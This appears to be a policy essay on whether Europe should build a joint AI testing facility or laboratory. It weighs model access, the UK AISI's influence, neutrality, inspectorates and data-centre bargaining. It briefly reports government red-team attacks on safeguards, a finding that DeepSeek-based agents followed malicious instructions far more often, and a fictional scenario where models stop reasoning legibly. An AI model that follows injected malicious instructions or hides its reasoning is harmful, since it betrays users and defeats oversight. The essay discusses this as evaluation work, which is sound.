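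The best answer is to separate membership in the facility from access to companies' models. Governments would fund the facility, approve its budget and receive its conclusions and urgent warnings, but their officials would have no right to see a company's model or files. As at CERN, staff could not take instructions from any government. Anthropic and the US government would have to trust perhaps 40 vetted people in one building rather than thousands of officials in 20 capitals.

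The facility's legal status could help it protect companies' secrets. Chatham House argues that CERN's treaty, with its privileges and immunities, gives it more protection from political pressure than any national laboratory has. Such immunities usually stop a host country's police and courts from searching premises or seizing files. But they could also make it harder for a company to sue after a leak, so the facility should agree in advance to arbitration and compensation.

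There is some evidence that a body with many member states can still get access to frontier models. Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO, which has 32 member states. ENISA, which serves all 27 EU states, also gained access eventually. NATO is an imperfect precedent, because the United States belongs to it and because using a model to find flaws is less sensitive than publishing a judgement on it.

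Washington would probably insist on testing models first. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The Europeans could accept testing second as long as they still received each model before its release, and they could offer their results in return. Brundage says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so Washington has something to gain from allied testers.

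Article 92 of the AI Act gives companies a different reason to enter voluntary agreements, even if it doesn't apply before release. It lets the AI Office demand access to a model once it is released in the EU, and most companies would rather hear about a serious problem privately beforehand than during an investigation.

None of this would help against another ban like the one in June. Anthropic would have to obey it whatever it had promised a European laboratory, and the AI Office might have no power over a model that never reached the EU market. An agreement between the EU and the US government that guaranteed an exception for a named group of testers would protect access better than any contract with a company.

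## Would testing expertise make others listen to Europe?

Supporters of a European facility often assume that knowing more about dangerous AI models would give Europe more influence over them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments and AI companies listen to people who know frontier models first-hand.
2. Europe has too little of this knowledge.
3. A shared European body would supply it better than national institutes or contractors.
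4. That body has to be a research facility, not just a team of testers.
5. Washington, Beijing and the companies would accept its findings.

If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of being true, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But Europe doesn't need all five to be true to gain safety credibility. If step 4 is wrong, for example, Europe could still gain it from a team of testers and save the cost of a laboratory.

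### What Britain got for its testing

Britain is the best test of step 1, because no other European government has put as much into examining frontier models.

The UK AISI has influenced companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported fixing weaknesses that the institute had found in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. That month, Anthropic reported that it had restructured some of its safeguards after an attack by British and American government testers. Both companies chose what to disclose, though, and any company will readily fix a flaw when doing so takes little effort or money. There is no well-known case of a developer cancelling a profitable release because the institute objected.

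Other governments work with the institute too. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence and has the support of about 30 countries.

It is harder to credit the institute with any international agreement. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised the risks of frontier AI. But Britain was only just launching the institute at the time, and it got those signatures by holding a summit rather than through testing.

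Britain's access also proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld one model and the White House asked for a delay on others. The White House relented within three weeks. American officials may have valued the British results or just wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally.

Britain had other advantages besides its testing expertise. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British and American intelligence services share a great deal. Canada belongs to the same intelligence alliance, and Chatham House lists it among the first countries to create an AI safety institute. Yet the UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved when Anthropic announced Mythos. Canada's institute began with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of what Britain's spends annually. So an alliance with Washington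 and a small institute don't seem to be enough. This is some evidence that expertise matters, although one comparison can't prove it.

### What European governments don't know

Step 2 is largely true of governments. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* points out that European policymakers often rely on outside sources to judge technical claims about AI, because Europe has no leading frontier developer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The Centre says Britain has begun to build substantial capacity through its institute, while similar efforts on the continent are still at an early stage.

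*Europe 2031* (2026), a partly fictional account of how Europe might fall behind in AI, adds that most European civil servants are not allowed to use frontier models at work, for data-protection reasons. In a draft, a fictional Commission lawyer dismisses Anthropic's claims about Mythos as marketing, since nobody can check them without the model. The real Commission was in much the same position for months.

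Europe did have the UK AISI's published results, which were far better than Anthropic's word alone. Relying on Britain is reasonable as long as Britain has access and shares what it learns. But the institute doesn't publish everything, and European officials who have never run such a test may not know what to ask.

Europe's universities are in a better position. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, for example, has an AI safety group that studies attacks on models' safeguards. Governments could hire such researchers, so with funding they could largely fix the shortage in a few years.

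### One joint team or 27 national ones

The case for pooling is strongest for small countries. If CERN's contribution shares applied to an institute with the UK AISI's budget of about €76 million a year, Germany would pay €15.5 million and Estonia about €120,000. Estonia would pay less than the cost of one experienced tester to share a team it could not build alone.

Developers would probably prefer a joint team too. Few would agree to 27 security reviews and 27 sets of visitors for each new model, and any that had to choose among countries would pick the largest.

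In *Getting frontier access*, written the day after Germany announced its institute, Grimm sees national institutes as possible go-betweens for European governments and American AI companies. Such institutes have an important advantage because they can work closely with their own country's intelligence service, as the UK AISI does, whereas the EU has no equivalent of GCHQ. A joint team could run the tests and pass urgent findings to national institutes, which would handle anything involving state secrets.

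Europe should also keep working with Britain. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible relationships between the UK AISI and the EU's AI Office: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The right choice depends on the task. European and British testers could build simulations together to save money, but run some of their tests separately, because teams that use all the same methods are likely to make the same mistakes. Enforcement has to stay separate, since only the AI Office can enforce EU law.

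A contractor could start sooner than a new institute, but its staff may leave with what they have learned when the contract ends, and its next client may be an AI developer. The Commission promised in July to set up evaluation capacity, and it would do better to fund one team for at least five years than to divide the money among short contracts.

### Does it have to be a laboratory?

Step 4 is the weakest. Testers need to do some research, but British testers manage without a frontier model or anything on the scale of CERN.

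The best argument for a larger facility is that it could produce methods for everyone to use. Chatham House mentions tests of models' robustness, tools for auditing AI systems and datasets for finding harmful biases, all of which companies might undersupply. If American developers adopted a European test for deception, they would be relying on Europe's judgement to some extent. Some of this research could begin without anyone's permission, because studying how models work internally may not require the latest models.

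The sensitive research that the Centre for Future Generations wants done in-house justifies a secure building, but it doesn't justify training a competitor to the leading American models. The centre's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* sensibly recommends starting on a high-security data centre now because it will take years to build.

A laboratory that tried to compete would probably stay behind. In the draft of *Europe 2031*, an invented European company called Lumos trails the American leader by 13 months in January 2028 and by 16 months in November. By then, American companies' own models help them make algorithmic progress 2.2 times as fast as people could alone, compared with 1.2 times for Lumos. The numbers are guesses, but it is plausible that better models speed up research and so widen the lead. Testers without the best models would also fall behind, because they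 increasingly need them as research assistants. A testing body can avoid this problem if other developers give it access to their models, which they are much less likely to do for a competitor.

The laboratory might also take safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good. Chatham House worries that researchers who moved would be less able to notice risks as they arise, and Ho and colleagues raised the same concern in 2023 about their own proposal for an international safety project. Someone inside a company can sometimes get a model fixed before anyone outside has heard of it.

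How much this matters depends on the facility's size. If Olson is right that the world's AI safety workers might fit on one transatlantic flight, there are only a few hundred of them. A laboratory with 3,000 employees could hire a large share of them to fill a small part of its staff. A testing body that hired 20 of them and trained 80 other scientists would do little harm and might enlarge the field.

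### Can a champion of sovereignty be a fair judge?

Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of an effort to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. The European Commission discusses frontier AI in terms of competitiveness, sovereignty and security. If a body with those aims reported that an American model was dangerous, the model's developer could easily reply that Europe just wanted to sell its own models.

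Something similar has already happened to a Chinese company. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The tests may well have been sound, but the announcement gave Beijing an easy excuse to ignore them.

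A testing body doesn't have to be perfectly neutral to be credible. Developers work with both CAISI, which belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business, and the British testers, who examine models from Google DeepMind, London's best-known AI company. Even CERN took a side in March 2022, when its council suspended Russia's observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Chatham House notes. That decision gave nobody a reason to doubt CERN's scientific findings.

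It matters more whether others can check the findings. If the facility reports that a model took over a simulated network, the developer can repeat the attack and doesn't need to trust the facility. A finding that a model is safe can't be checked so simply, so everyone else has to rely on the testers' skill and honesty. A new European body should therefore expect others to accept its warnings long before they accept its findings that a model is safe.

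This is encouraging for dealings with China, because a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights can't stop Europeans from testing it, and can rerun any test it disputes. The Chinese government is much less likely to hand over unreleased models. The US government would probably take a European warning seriously if American testers could reproduce it, but the White House seems very unlikely to delay an American release on Europe's word alone.

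The facility would look fairer if it tested Mistral's and EFAI's models in the same way as everyone else's and reported the results just as bluntly. It should announce what counts as a failure before running a test. Including members from outside the EU would also help, as would managing the facility separately from any laboratory that builds models, since otherwise it would be judging its own rivals.

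The facility could also publish predictions, such as a 70% chance that a downloadable model will complete a particular attack simulation within a year, and later report how many came true. After 50 predictions, outsiders could judge the facility by its record instead of by where it is based.

A European facility's findings might help the AI Office fine developers under the AI Act, whereas the UK AISI can't fine anyone. A cautious developer would therefore show the European testers as little as possible. To address this, the facility's agreements with developers should state which pre-release findings go to the AI Office. One sensible rule would be to pass on only serious dangers that the developer refuses to fix.

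### What carries over from the worldwide plans

Europeans weren't the first to suggest a CERN for AI. In July 2017, a year before CLAIRE published its vision, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called in the *New York Times* for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN. CLAIRE lists his article, "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward", among publications about the idea. Marcus's main complaint then was that AI was progressing too slowly.

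According to Chatham House's summary, Marcus was arguing by 2023 that such a laboratory could take safety research further than any one company or country. Europe could achieve part of this by pooling money from 20 or more countries, but it couldn't bring in most of the people who build frontier models, because they work for companies in the United States and China.

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is a better model for Europe. It relies on agreements with developers, so it needs willing companies but doesn't need every major government to take part. A few European countries could start one and let others join later.

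The most radical version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would stop everyone else from trying. This could end the race between companies if the major powers agreed to it, but it makes no sense for one region, because a European MAGIC could forbid Mistral to compete with it but not the leading companies, which are outside Europe.

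Brundage would begin with a small coalition of companies and countries and let it grow into the world's leading AI project. With a large enough lead, the project could slow down whenever safety required it. A European laboratory that trained frontier models would have the opposite effect, because it would add a competitor and give the leaders less time to be careful. EFAI is too small for this to matter much. The objection is more serious for the laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations wanted, and it would become stronger the better that laboratory did.

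Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a worldwide CERN for AI is that nobody has written a detailed plan that addresses obvious doubts about feasibility, especially why companies and governments would find it in their interest to join. European planners have given more detail on some points, including the cost of connecting the chips, but they have said much less about why OpenAI or Anthropic should cooperate.

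To help with that, a European testing facility could adapt one of Brundage's suggestions, which is to have skilled attackers, such as the American National Security Agency, regularly test the project's defences. The facility could invite the security teams of the companies whose models it hoped to examine. If Anthropic's team tried to break in and failed, Anthropic would have more reason to trust the facility than a certificate could give it.

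### Inspectors instead of researchers

Some people who worry about AI safety think governments need inspectors more than another research centre. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments would agree on red lines that no AI system may cross, then set up an agency to check that companies kept to them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for a body like the IAEA.

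The case for inspectors rests on the view that AI safety lacks enforcement more than knowledge. The UK AISI's experience partly supports this, since a company can read its findings and release the model anyway, which a law would change but more research wouldn't.

Inspectors still have to know what to look for. The IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse the samples that inspectors bring back. Its scientists can identify traces of uranium very reliably, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI model will deceive its users. A treaty might forbid models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but somebody would have to design the test and decide what score was too high.

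An AI agency with worldwide powers would also need the consent of the United States and China. In Europe, the AI Office already has some of an inspectorate's powers but too few people able to use them well. A testing team would therefore strengthen enforcement in Europe even without a treaty. The inspectorate argument is much stronger against spending billions on a laboratory that builds models than against funding a testing team.

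The IAEA's history also shows that a government that has already made up its mind can ignore even very good inspectors. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. He was right about both, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

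### Buying access instead of building models

Two publications from 2026 suggest that Europe should seek influence mainly through its economic strength. The more important is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published in September. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group that produced it, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, edited it. The group's senior members include Bengio, the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, and Margrethe Vestager, a former vice-president of the Commission. It isn't a consensus document, so the members don't necessarily agree with all of it.

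The strategy treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as essential. Europe could get this from foreign companies or by building its own models, and the group concentrates on foreign companies because a successful European project would be so expensive. It estimates that a serious attempt would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, as Nič (2026) reports in *Evropa a špičková AI*. A half-hearted attempt would "probably" be the worst option.

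That is at least 23 times what the Centre for Future Generations asked for in 2024. But the Centre says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, €35 billion in 2024 would become about €430 billion in 2026, so much of the difference may come from the two-year wait. EFAI's €1 billion would be far too little to catch up with the leaders, but it is a respectable budget for research they have neglected.

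The strategy's main proposal is that European countries offer AI companies land, electricity and quick permits for data centres. In return, the companies would guarantee Europeans the same access to their models as customers in their home countries, including through restricted programmes like Project Glasswing. According to Nič, a company that broke the agreement could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, the use of its chips.

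Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the group wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from about 5% to 15% by 2030, and wants willing countries to use their control over key suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The target is ambitious. If the world's capacity doubled every year until then, Europe would need almost 50 times its current capacity to reach it.

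*Europe 2031*, a scenario told as a story, reaches a similar conclusion. It came out on 11 June, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. One of its authors, Alex Petropoulos, led the Centre's 2025 blueprint for a CERN for AI. Another, Daan Juijn, was at the Centre when he wrote a report on AGI with Negele and colleagues. Yet the scenario calls it "unlikely that Europe can still meaningfully compete in LLMs", the large language models behind today's chatbots. Its five recommendations include more computing power and a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, but neither a frontier laboratory nor a testing institute.

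The draft includes a European laboratory, under the name EFAI had before its launch. It receives €2 billion in autumn 2026 and makes impressive progress in understanding how models work, but an American company hires away four of its best researchers. By 2028 models no longer reason in words that people can read, and the AI Office is too busy with two legal cases to respond. In reality, the seven governments launched EFAI in December with about half that amount, and it isn't due to open until the second quarter of 2027.

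The story is fiction, so it can't prove that a laboratory would fail. Even in the story, the laboratory's research makes AI more reliable throughout the world, and the laboratory disappoints only people who expected it to give Europe power.

*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* points out that the scenario presents a single risk, Europe's dependence on foreign models. Juijn and Petropoulos do think there is a serious chance that advanced AI will go badly wrong, and hope a stronger Europe could help prevent it. The strategy and the scenario aren't entirely independent, because the Arq Foundation, where Juijn and Petropoulos work, helped fund the scenario, and *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* lists someone from the foundation among its special advisers.

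Both publications assume that others will listen to Europe because they need something from it. This is a useful correction to step 1, since Britain's expertise got it access to models but couldn't guarantee that the access would last. But if Europe used its data centres or ASML's machines to demand a safer model, it would still need experts who could tell whether it had got one.

The two approaches would work well together. Access on the same terms as American customers wouldn't let anyone test a model before its release, or even look for dangerous abilities afterwards if the company's terms of use forbade it. European governments could therefore ask for pre-release access for a named team of testers in every data-centre contract, which would be a small concession for the companies. The team's budget shouldn't come from those data centres, or its members might hesitate to publish a finding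 that could drive a company away.
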